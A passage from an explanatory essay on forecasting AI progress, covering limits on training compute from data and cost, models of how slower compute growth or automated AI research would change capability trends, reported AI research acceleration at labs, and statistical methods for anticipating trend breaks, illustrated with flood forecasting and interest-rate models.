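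Using each of those tokens once would support a run of about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which the trend passed in early 2026. The post cites research suggesting models can use the same text up to about five times without much loss. Five passes would raise the limit to 3.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which the trend reaches in early 2028. Both limits assume unfiltered web text is good enough, and filtering out most of it would lower them a lot. But at the older ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP needs only about 115 trillion tokens.

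Text runs out gradually, because each repetition is less useful than the last. Developers can also generate text with existing models or spend more on reinforcement learning, which needs problems with checkable answers instead of more web pages. Epoch AI says the supply of such problems could also be a bottleneck, but nobody has published a comparable level for it.

### Money

Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train. If the cost grows 3.5-fold a year, a run would cost about $21 billion in mid-2028 and $75 billion in mid-2029. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on all its compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost more than $1 trillion at September 2024 rental prices. The trend reaches that size in early 2030, when such a run would still cost more than $100 billion even if chips keep improving by 49% a year.

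Revenue has grown fast enough to make some of this plausible. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion in May. But worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and the cloud companies leading the construction were spending most of their operating profits on it.

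So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to expand faster than this spending by taking a larger share of the chips. Once they have most of the chips, growth of 4 times a year would require total spending to more than double annually, even with better chips. If spending only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, nearly 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth, and that otherwise the industry will enter a new regime within a few years.

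Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains why growth in training compute could slow gradually rather than stop suddenly. Investors facing uncertain returns will pay for one expansion, see what the resulting product earns, and then decide on the next. Larger projects take longer to build, so each round takes more time than the last. Even if spending stayed flat, the number of chips would keep rising for years, and each new generation would be better.

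### Hard limits and rising costs

Of these limits, only latency stops growth however much developers spend, and it does so only for a given design and training time. Developers cannot use more than 100% of the world's chips, but chipmakers can increase the supply. Efficiency losses, repeated text, longer construction and higher prices all make the next doubling more expensive, but not impossible.

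The slowdown after 2018 suggests that rising costs slow growth before an absolute limit does. The world was spending about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware at the time, so developers were far from such a limit. The trend may therefore bend before the latest possible date, which is around 2032 for latency. It may also bend later than the earliest date, because developers have repeatedly found substitutes when one approach became expensive. They bought more chips, trained for longer, combined sites, and moved compute into reinforcement learning.

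Substitutes that ease one constraint also tighten another. Longer runs need fewer chips but delay the product, and larger models make better use of scarce text but cost more to run. With several costs rising between 2027 and 2029, growth seems more likely to me to slow gradually from 5 times a year than to stop sharply or continue at the same rate for another decade.

 

### How slower growth would affect capability

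Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derived a simple rule: if compute grows half as fast, time horizons grow half as fast too. Their model has two equations:

*Y* = *F*(*AC*) and d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) · *E*^λ.

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *E* is the compute used for experiments. *A* measures how efficiently algorithms use training compute. In the second equation, experiments improve algorithms, and β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find. For *A* to grow at a steady rate, *A*^(−β) · *E*^λ must stay constant, so *A* grows λ/β times as fast as *E*.

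If *F* is a power law with exponent γ, and if training and experimental compute both grow at rate *g*, the growth rate of the time horizon is

γ(1 + λ/β)*g*.

The coefficient of *g* is constant, which gives the rule. Slower compute growth leaves developers with both smaller training runs and fewer experiments to improve their algorithms.

Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms. They estimated most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The largest models fell slightly below the line, and the researchers don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

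They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In the resulting forecast, AI can complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than on the old trend. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining doublings happen at the slower rate. Suppose the horizon is 12 hours when its doubling time lengthens from four months to eight. A horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, then arrives 15 months late, and a horizon of one working year arrives about 30 months late.

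Including human researchers in the model changes little, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. Allowing for the weaker gains of the largest models has a much larger effect, lengthening the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

The exact proportion is less certain than the direction. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that time horizons had grown at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025, about as fast as OpenAI's compute. Since then the doubling time has fallen to about four months, which means horizons grow 8 times a year, while OpenAI's compute grew about 4 times a year in 2024 and 2025. On a logarithmic scale, horizons were growing about one and a half times as fast as compute. Better training methods could explain the difference and might also soften a future slowdown. The model also excludes the possibility that AI systems could improve algorithms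 without more compute for experiments.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects a slowdown for a different reason. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates from OpenAI's published results that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the budget, he argues, most further gains will have to come from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

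In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord*, from early 2026, Ord thought the compute used for reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and tenfold again after that. At a tenfold increase every four months, both increases would take eight months in total. He predicted a slight slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+", but allowed that developers might find something new to scale.

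Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly, so today's expensive reasoning may soon be cheap. It adds that data on reinforcement learning are limited, and that methods have probably become more efficient since the early reasoning models Ord studied. Reinforcement learning also lets models do some tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference. These are good reasons to doubt that the 10,000-fold figure will keep holding, but budgets still limit repeated tenfold increases.

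Public scores through November 2026 show no clear slowdown, which is consistent with both Ord's forecast of a small effect that year and no effect. Ord also warned that METR's time horizons could keep rising after progress per dollar had slowed, because developers can raise their scores on a test that ignores cost by spending more on each answer.

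## Could automated AI research make progress speed up past a threshold?

Slower growth in compute would bend the capability trend downwards. The trend could bend upwards if AI systems take over the work of improving algorithms, a process that Whitfill and colleagues left out of their model. Better AI would then speed up research, which would improve AI further. Whether this feedback makes progress accelerate or fade depends on its strength, and the threshold between the two need not lie at any particular level of capability.

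People often call this process recursive self-improvement. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note by two of its researchers, says that some people apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only to fully autonomous growth. The researchers prefer *self-sustaining acceleration*, which means that progress speeds up even when the outside inputs, human researchers and computers, do not grow.

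### The condition for acceleration

The equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithms also describes this feedback, if *E* stands for all research effort, human or AI, instead of only the compute used for experiments. In suitable units, the efficiency of software, *A*, grows at the rate

*g* = *E*^λ · *A*^(−β).

As before, β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, while λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research.

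While people supply the effort and *E* grows at a steady rate *g*_E, software growth settles at

*g* = *r* · *g*_E, where *r* = λ/β.

Each doubling of effort thus brings *r* doublings of software.

Now suppose that AI supplies the effort and *E* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate becomes

*g* = *A*^(λ−β).

Every improvement raises the growth rate if *r* is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, and lowers it if *r* is below 1. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With β = 0.5 and *r* = 1.2, that factor is 0.93, and infinitely many doublings would take only about 15 times as long as the first. Like von Foerster's population formula, the equation must fail before then.

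Steady growth before automation does not show which case applies. In every row of the invented example below, β is 0.5 and software improves threefold a year while people do the research. The last column describes what happens after automation.

| Yearly growth in human effort | *r* | Length of the tenth doubling after automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.58 | 0.16 times the first |
| 3 times | 1.00 | Same as the first |
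| 5 times | 0.68 | 2.7 times the first |

An analyst who tracks only software sees the same straight line in all three cases. She can tell the cases apart by also measuring how fast effort grew. This makes the threshold easier to study in advance than the capacity of a bucket that has never filled.

Even after a developer crosses the threshold, the acceleration can take a long time to show. With β = 0.5 and *r* = 1.1, each doubling takes only 3% less time than the last, and after ten doublings the doubling time has fallen by 29%. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a related model. It also shows that progress can be rapid without any self-amplification, for example when developers add other inputs quickly. Neither fast growth nor a steady trend is therefore enough to tell whether a developer has crossed the threshold.

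### How limited compute weakens the loop

Researchers need computers to test their ideas, and automation does not by itself supply more of them. Suppose effort combines labour *L* and experimental compute *X*:

*E* = *L*^*a* · *X*^(1−*a*).

If AI raises *L* in proportion to *A* while *X* stays fixed, effort grows as *A*^*a*, so progress accelerates only if *a* · *r* > 1. If labour and compute are equally important, *a* is 0.5, so *r* must exceed 2.

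This formula still lets enough labour make up for any shortage of compute. But if every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, extra labour becomes useless once the computers are fully occupied, and the loop stops however large *r* is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier attempt to measure how well labour and compute can replace each other was inconclusive.

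More efficient software may relieve the shortage. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns even without more chips. They note that algorithmic improvements have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same computers could run more and more of them. In the formula above, effective *X* would then rise with *A* too, and the condition would go back to *r* > 1. But this works only if researchers can keep learning from experiments on models of the same capability. If they must test ideas on ever more capable models, the larger experiments would use up the compute saved.

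Some algorithms also pay off only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with

capability = min(*A*, *T*) · *T*,

where *T* is training compute. Better software raises capability until *A* equals *T*, after which capability stays at *T*² until someone builds more computers.

A third delay is the time needed to train a new model from scratch, which is months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the time to produce each new generation of AI rapidly approaches zero. If each generation took at least three months, at most four could fit into a year. Progress could still be extremely fast, but each generation would have to bring a finite improvement.

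AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose a training run has two necessary steps whose costs add up, so that total efficiency *A* is given by 1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂. If both steps start at an efficiency of 2, total efficiency is 1. If AI then makes the second step ten times as efficient and the first stays the same, the total rises to 1.8, and no further improvement in the second step can take it beyond 2. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares today's agents to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but picks the low-hanging fruit. A company could measure a real acceleration while agents work through the easier improvements, and see it end soon afterwards.

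### Estimates of *r*

Eth and Davidson based their case on historical data about how much AI algorithms have improved with research effort. Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Epoch AI, 2025). Much of the probability lay above the threshold of 1, but the ranges were very wide and extended below it. Ho and Whitfill also warned that the available measures of research inputs and outputs are poor.

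More elaborate models have the same weakness. Davidson and Houlden (2025) extended the argument to how far and how fast software could improve in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, and called the result a back-of-the-envelope calculation. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that half the inputs to one important estimate were guesses by five lab employees, and worried that the formal presentation would make the guesses look like evidence.

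Published estimates of software progress alone vary enough to support most positions in the debate. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2.5, 3, 3.5 or 10 a year. The lower two cover pretraining, and the higher two cover the whole process of building a model. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort grew threefold a year, which gives values of *r* from 0.8 to 2.1. Effort is no easier to measure, because it includes the computing time that AI agents use for research, and developers publish almost nothing about that.

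### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the assumption that effort rises in proportion to software. They follow the loop through three links instead:

- how much software improves when research effort grows, which is *r*;
- how many ECI points a model gains when software improves;
- how much research effort rises with each ECI point.

Multiplying the strengths of the three links gives the strength of the loop, and acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds 1. For the first link, they use *r* = 1. For the second, they use the relation between ECI scores and training compute, assuming that better software helps as much as more compute. This implies that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the product to reach 1, those 4.5 points must double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

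The third link is the least certain. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By the time of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which comes to about 9% per point, or one doubling of effort every 8 points. The strength of the loop is then 4.5/8, or about 0.56.

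They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and it covers only labour, which is one part of research effort. If labour and compute matter equally, quadrupling labour doubles research effort. The table combines both the fourfold and twofold figures with the four estimates of software progress.

| Software progress per year | *r* | Loop strength, effort up fourfold | Loop strength, effort up twofold |
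|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 1.18 | 0.59 |

Only one combination exceeds 1, and it relies on the highest estimate of software progress and an inflated estimate of effort. This supports Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. But the values are averages over more than a year in which the loop was getting stronger. They expect each new ECI point to add more to research than the last, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The most recent points could already be worth 15% each even if the average is 9%.

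In another version of their model, AI earns money that pays for more chips and data, which in turn produce better AI. This makes acceleration easier to sustain, but the extra loops are slower because data centres take time to build. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code against a clear score, from the broad capabilities that the rest of the economy needs. Narrow capabilities could accelerate on their own, because they are enough to keep the research loop running.

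### The AI Futures model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, connects this feedback to METR's time horizons. It first extrapolates the horizons to the length at which an AI system could replace a company's entire coding staff. It then adjusts the projected date for slower growth in compute and labour, which would delay it, and for AI's help with research, which would bring it forward.

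The forecasters also assume that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, even without automation. They expect AI to eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, which would make its time horizon infinite. An exponential curve gives a finite horizon at every date, so at some point the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially. The argument is sound if such systems are possible, but it doesn't establish when the doubling times start to shorten. That might not happen until horizons reach several years, far beyond anything METR has measured. The forecasters acknowledge that the answer depends on how one interprets a time horizon, and their online model lets users choose a plain exponential instead.

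Once AI can do all the coding, progress depends increasingly on *research taste*, the ability to choose good directions, pick informative experiments and learn from the results. Faster coding helps less as experiments use up the available compute, but better taste gets more out of each experiment. In some simulations, once AI also matches the best human researchers in taste, taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. This is the condition *r* > 1 again, with taste as the source of effort, and it makes each doubling of capability come sooner than the last, even with fixed compute. In the others, the acceleration fades until the company gets more chips.

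The forecasts depend heavily on assumptions. The group's earlier model gave median dates of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, and the new one gave 2032. Most of the change came from a different way of modelling automation rather than new data. After allowing for errors in the model, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave an 80% range of mid-2027 to 2085 for full automation of coding. He gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year, and a 60% chance within three. Only some of the model's parameters are based on measurements, and the forecasters describe the others as intuitive guesses.

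### What the laboratories report

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The figure measures how much of the work Claude directs, not how much faster the company advances. A system could lead a quarter of the projects and have little effect if those projects were the easy ones. Anthropic said it had not yet seen a sustained twofold acceleration.

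That account has changed quickly. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. In early November, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that to meet this threshold, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must plausibly be the reason. She believes Anthropic has already crossed it.

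Her reading relies on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the 1.9-fold estimate discussed earlier. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are handled, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and a smaller share of the initial acceleration in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have contributed about 0.7 points of the 0.9-point increase.

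This is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own percentage because METR is independent, but the underlying data still come from Anthropic, which also redacted the evidence about causes. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

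#### What a doubled pace implies

Research can double in speed while the loop is still below the threshold. If a company adds a large amount of AI labour, research speeds up whatever the value of *r*. Ideas then run out sooner, and if *r* is below 1, the pace falls back unless something else keeps adding effort. Cotra similarly argues that because Anthropic's human workforce is growing at about the old rate, the help from AI has to keep increasing just to hold progress at the doubled pace.

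She also estimates how large that help must already be. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so software progress must more than double for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and its cause, she estimates that software progress must be perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. She raises this to about 10 times because ideas would also be used up faster, but calls the estimate very uncertain.

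The Indian Express reported that, in informal polls, Anthropic employees said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, doubling research effort would put the loop above the threshold if the newer model is less than 4.5 ECI points ahead of Mythos 5. But applying those figures to the polls treats employees' impressions of their own productivity as a measure of the company's research effort. In May, METR judged that a similar Anthropic survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to estimate such gains. The polls are better evidence that the productivity gains are growing than that they have reached a factor of 12.

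#### The case against an imminent takeoff

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This puts its strength at 0.1 to 0.2, well below the 0.56 that follows from Cunningham and colleagues' figures. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons, which include OpenAI's task results. He also expects each gain in capability to add less speed than the last, and further progress to need exponentially more compute and money. In September, he saw no sign that progress had accelerated.

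METR's November report weakens that last argument, at least for Anthropic. METR found that human researchers remained in control there and that most of the acceleration came from their use of AI as an assistant. OpenAI's task results, in which agents working alone still fail at most tasks of a few hours, are weaker evidence against this finding than they first appear. An agent that fails half its tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time if she can spot the failures quickly. OpenAI's results are more relevant to the later stage, when AI would have to do the work without her. They are also self-reported, and OpenAI chose the tasks.

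Diminishing returns are the more serious objection. Noahpinion reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it takes more resources than the last. In the growth equation, that means effort has grown faster than the results alone suggest, which lowers *r*. OpenAI's spending on AI for its own researchers fits this concern. A chart described by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily use rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Progress would have to speed up a great deal to match that increase in effort, though some of the spending may produce results only in later models.

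Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, expects the returns to automated AI research to improve suddenly, according to the blog Noahpinion. In mathematics, AI went from adding numbers unreliably to solving famous open problems within a few years, and he thinks the same persistence with many small, neglected ideas will pay off in AI research. The comparison is weaker where AI research needs expensive experiments, because a mathematician can check a proof without training a model.

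METR has tested agents on one such problem without relying on a developer's reports. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each further 1% of speed took people roughly 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, most of it spent on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record of March 2026. The agents made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. They started from code that people had already optimised heavily, with few easy improvements left.

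## What can a forecaster do about a threshold not yet crossed?

Nobody has observed training runs much larger than today's, or AI systems that do most AI research without people. Statistical tests for breaks need data from both sides of a threshold, so they can't help a forecaster before it is crossed. She can study similar cases, look for warning signs in the system's ordinary behaviour, account for the chance of a break when she makes her forecast, and track the variable that drives the trend.

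### Learning from similar rivers

In July 2021, floods in western Germany and neighbouring countries killed almost 200 people. Flows were up to four times larger than any in the region's records. In *Megafloods in Europe can be anticipated from observations in hydrologically similar catchments*, Bertola, Blöschl and colleagues (2023) investigated whether data from other European rivers could have given warning of such floods.

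One study used the highest flow of each year from 8,023 gauges, with an average record of 51 years, to identify 510 floods since 2000 that would have surprised a local analyst. Each flood was far outside the river's usual range and followed at least 20 years of measurements. It was also at least three times as rare as the next largest flood, according to a curve fitted to the local record.

For each of these floods, the researchers used only data from earlier years. They looked for *donor* rivers in the same climatic region with a similar catchment area, average annual flood and variability from year to year. They left outliers out of this comparison, because someone predicting a river's first extreme flood knows only its ordinary ones. They then drew the line

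log *q* = *a* + *b* log *A*,

where *q* is the peak flow per square kilometre and *A* is the catchment area. Floods across the whole region determined the slope, *b*. The researchers raised the line by increasing *a* until no earlier flood on any donor river lay above it. Its height at the target river's catchment area was the predicted limit.

Of the 510 floods, 95.5% stayed below their limits. The River Ahr in Germany peaked in 2021 at 0.80 cubic metres per second per square kilometre, below its limit of 1.57. Its 590 donors included rivers in Romania, Bulgaria and Poland. With records of average length, they would supply about 30,000 river-years of data, a thousand times as much as one 30-year record, though not all of it independent.

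The 95.5% shows that the limits were usually high enough, but at least 85% of the floods were less than three-quarters of their limits. When the researchers accepted less similar donors, even more floods fell below the limits, because a larger group of donors is more likely to include an extreme flood. Bertola and colleagues therefore describe the limits as a possible worst case, whereas other methods provide best estimates. They consider the limits too high for most flood defences but useful for emergency planning and for testing very large dams.

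### What is a similar case for AI?

A forecaster who wants to use other trends as evidence about AI needs ones that resemble AI's and have already passed a comparable threshold. Data from other AI developers helps little, because they train similar systems at the same scale or smaller. Older technologies have longer histories. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, examined 38 technological trends for sudden jumps.

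AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If an invention has now raised the record to 800, that is 100 years of progress in 5, so AI Impacts would count it as a 95-year discontinuity. Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 12 had one of at least a century that departed clearly from the earlier trend.

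Changes in slope matter more for long-range forecasts than jumps in level, and they were also common. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed relatively sharply. In 14 of them, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. A jump may therefore be a sign of a new slope, although Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

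Some of the changes in slope were very large. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts (carries electricity without resistance) had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. After the discovery of a new class of materials in the 1980s, it rose by 5.7 degrees a year, 14 times as fast. By comparison, a fall in METR's doubling time from seven months to four makes the slope only 1.75 times as steep.

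These frequencies are a poor estimate of how often an ordinary trend breaks. AI Impacts (2019) began with about ninety suggestions, many of them from questions on Facebook and Quora and from personal contacts. It chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, and regards the frequency it found as a loose upper bound. People who suggest examples of sudden progress are also unlikely to name a technology that gradually slowed down, so the collection provides little evidence about downward breaks.

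The count also depends on which curve the researchers extend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. Warships of the period fit a hyperbola better, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was 11 to 13 years ahead.

Two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years or more. One tracked chess program ratings from 1984 to 2018, and the other, for image recognition, had only two years of earlier data. Trends in single product features, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all other trends. This is a reason to expect more jumps on individual AI benchmarks than in broad indexes.

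Bertola and colleagues could also check their choice of donors. The extreme floods came at about the same time of year as the donors' largest floods, which suggests that the same processes caused both. Nobody has comparable evidence about which technologies are good donors for AI. The historical cases show that a slope can change by a factor of ten, which helps a forecaster set a worst case, but they are not enough to reliably estimate the probability of such a change.

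### Clues in ordinary behaviour

A forecaster may be able to detect a threshold from a river's everyday flow before any flood has reached it. *Foreseeing the propensity of rivers to extreme floods* (Basso, Merz and colleagues, 2023) predicts whether a river has such a threshold, called a flood divide, from two measurements that do not require a record of extreme floods.

The first is the *recession exponent*, which describes how quickly the river falls after a storm. If *q* is the flow, it falls at the rate

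−d*q*/d*t* = *Kq*^*n*,

where *K* is a constant and *n* is the exponent. If *n* is 1, the river loses the same fraction of its flow each day. If *n* is 2, doubling the flow also doubles the fraction lost. A high exponent indicates that the area feeding the river expands disproportionately as the catchment gets wetter. Floods then start to grow steeply at a smaller size.

The other measurement is the variability of daily flow, calculated as the standard deviation divided by the mean. A steady river usually has a wet catchment, so a moderate storm can take it past the divide. A more variable river's catchment often dries out between storms and can absorb more rain, so it takes a larger flood to pass the divide.

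Basso and colleagues combined the two measurements in a logistic regression to estimate the probability that a river has a divide. They fitted it to about three dozen cases, each covering one river in one season. They scored it by *balanced accuracy*, the average of its success rates on rivers with and without a divide. Random guessing would score 0.5. The regression scored 0.87 on cases left out of the fit, but only 0.60 on 2,519 additional cases.

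Most of the errors on the larger set were predicted divides that did not appear in the records. These errors were less common where records were longer, so some of these rivers probably have a divide that no recorded flood has reached. The larger set also included rivers affected by snowmelt, which the theory does not cover. Still, a score of 0.60 is too low for an engineer to rely on the prediction alone.

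AI researchers can make similar measurements on existing systems. They can record how much longer chips wait for data as a cluster grows, or whether doubling research effort still doubles the efficiency of software. Each measurement has a known connection to a possible threshold, as the recession exponent does. Basso and colleagues could test their method on rivers with known divides, but no group of AI developers has crossed the thresholds in question, so forecasters can't yet measure how often such signs give a false alarm.

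### Forecasts that allow for new breaks

If a series has broken before, a forecaster can assume it may break again. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, use past breaks to estimate how often new ones will occur and how large they will be.

In their main application, next month's interest rate depends on this month's:

*y*ₜ = *c* + φ*y*ₜ₋₁ + noise.

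A break changes *c*, φ and the size of the noise. The model assumes that the values for every regime come from a common distribution, which it estimates from the regimes so far. If past regimes were alike, the distribution is narrow and the next regime should be similar, but if they differed widely, the forecast has to cover a wide range.

The current regime continues each month with probability *p*, so it lasts another *h* months with probability *p*^*h*. The forecast is a weighted average of the forecasts for no break, one break, two breaks and so on. For next month, nearly all the weight is on the current regime, but further ahead more of it shifts to regimes that have not yet begun.

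In an earlier working paper, Pesaran and colleagues (2004) fitted the model to monthly rates on three-month US Treasury bills from 1947 to 1997, found six breaks, and forecast the next 60 months. The typical error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.00 to 2.06 points for three standard methods that did not allow for future breaks.

Interest rates fell sharply in 2001 and 2002. The actual rates were in the outer 10% of the forecast distribution about two-thirds of the time when the model assumed no new break, and never when it allowed breaks.

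All 60 forecasts started from the same month and followed the same sequence of rates, so together they amount to something closer to one success than to sixty. Allowing for breaks also widens the forecast range, so outcomes are less likely to fall outside it. The lower average error is better evidence, because a wider range alone would not improve the central forecast. Pesaran and colleagues accept that the simpler no-break forecast can work well if the last regime is long and a new break is very unlikely.

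A forecaster also has to decide whether to use data from before the last break. In *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (2006), Pesaran and Timmermann show that using them can be best. A line fitted to only the three points since a break has a typical slope error of 0.71σ per step, as calculated earlier. If the true slope changed by 0.5σ and the old slope is well known, keeping the old slope gives an error of about 0.5σ. Averaging the two slopes, with one-third of the weight on the new one, reduces the typical error to 0.41σ.

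The interest-rate model used data from seven regimes, but METR's series has only two clear slopes, about 1.7 doublings a year before 2024 and about 3 since. If slopes follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread, those two values give an 80% range for the next slope of −1.1 to 5.8 doublings a year. That range runs from shrinking time horizons to a doubling every two months. A forecaster who wants a narrower range needs evidence from outside the series to justify it.

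### The chance of a break within three years

Two simple calculations give initial estimates of the *break hazard*, the probability per year that the trend changes slope. They use the same series but different assumptions about time.

#### From the number of past breaks

Suppose breaks occur independently at a constant rate of λ per year. METR's series gives about seven years in which a break would have been visible, and it contains one clear break. Before seeing the data, an analyst can use the *Jeffreys prior*, a standard choice for someone with little information, which here gives λ a density proportional to 1/√λ. After *k* breaks in *T* years, the probability of none in the next *h* years is

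(*T*/(*T* + *h*))^(*k* + ½).

With one break in seven years, the chance of three more years without a break is 0.7^1.5, or 59%, so the chance of at least one break is 41%.

With only one break, the answer depends noticeably on the prior. Two other common priors, one proportional to 1/λ and the other constant in λ, give 30% and 51%. A forecaster could add the training compute series, which has had one break in about 14 years. If both series break at the same underlying rate, the combined record of two breaks in 21 years gives 28%.

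Assuming a constant rate is harder to defend than any of these priors. A constant rate suits a driver that fluctuates, but training compute and AI's contribution to research have both drifted upward, so the risk may stay low for years and then rise as one of them approaches a threshold. Compute may reach limits between 2027 and 2029, which is a reason to put the risk above its historical average.

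#### From the time since the last change

Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, proposes a different default for a forecaster who knows nothing about the process. Her median estimate of how much longer a trend will continue should equal the time since the trend last changed. This is a version of *Lindy's law*, the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer it tends to keep lasting.

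Alexander's example is a geyser with a sign giving the time since its last eruption. If a visitor arrives at a random moment, every point in the interval between eruptions is equally likely. The probability that an interval of age *a* lasts at least another *t* is then

*a*/(*a* + *t*).

Alexander dates the current AI trend to 2019, so *a* is seven years and the chance of a change within two years is 22%. But METR's slope appears to have changed around April 2024. If *a* is 2.6 years, the chance of another change is 43% within two years and 54% (3/5.6) within three. Counting the 2024 shift as a change therefore roughly doubles the two-year estimate.

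The rule is right on average if people arrive at random. For a geyser that erupts exactly every 90 minutes, half of all visitors come in the first half of the interval and wait longer than the time on the sign. The rule can still be badly wrong for an individual visitor. If the sign says the last eruption was 10 minutes ago, the rule gives an 86% chance of an eruption within the next hour, but the true chance is zero because 80 minutes remain.

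Forecasters don't make forecasts at random times, either. They pay more attention to AI trends after a surprising result, which may be the start of a new slope or only an outlier. The rule also implies that a break is most likely right after the previous one. That could be right if AI has entered an unstable period, but a series with one clear break can't confirm it.

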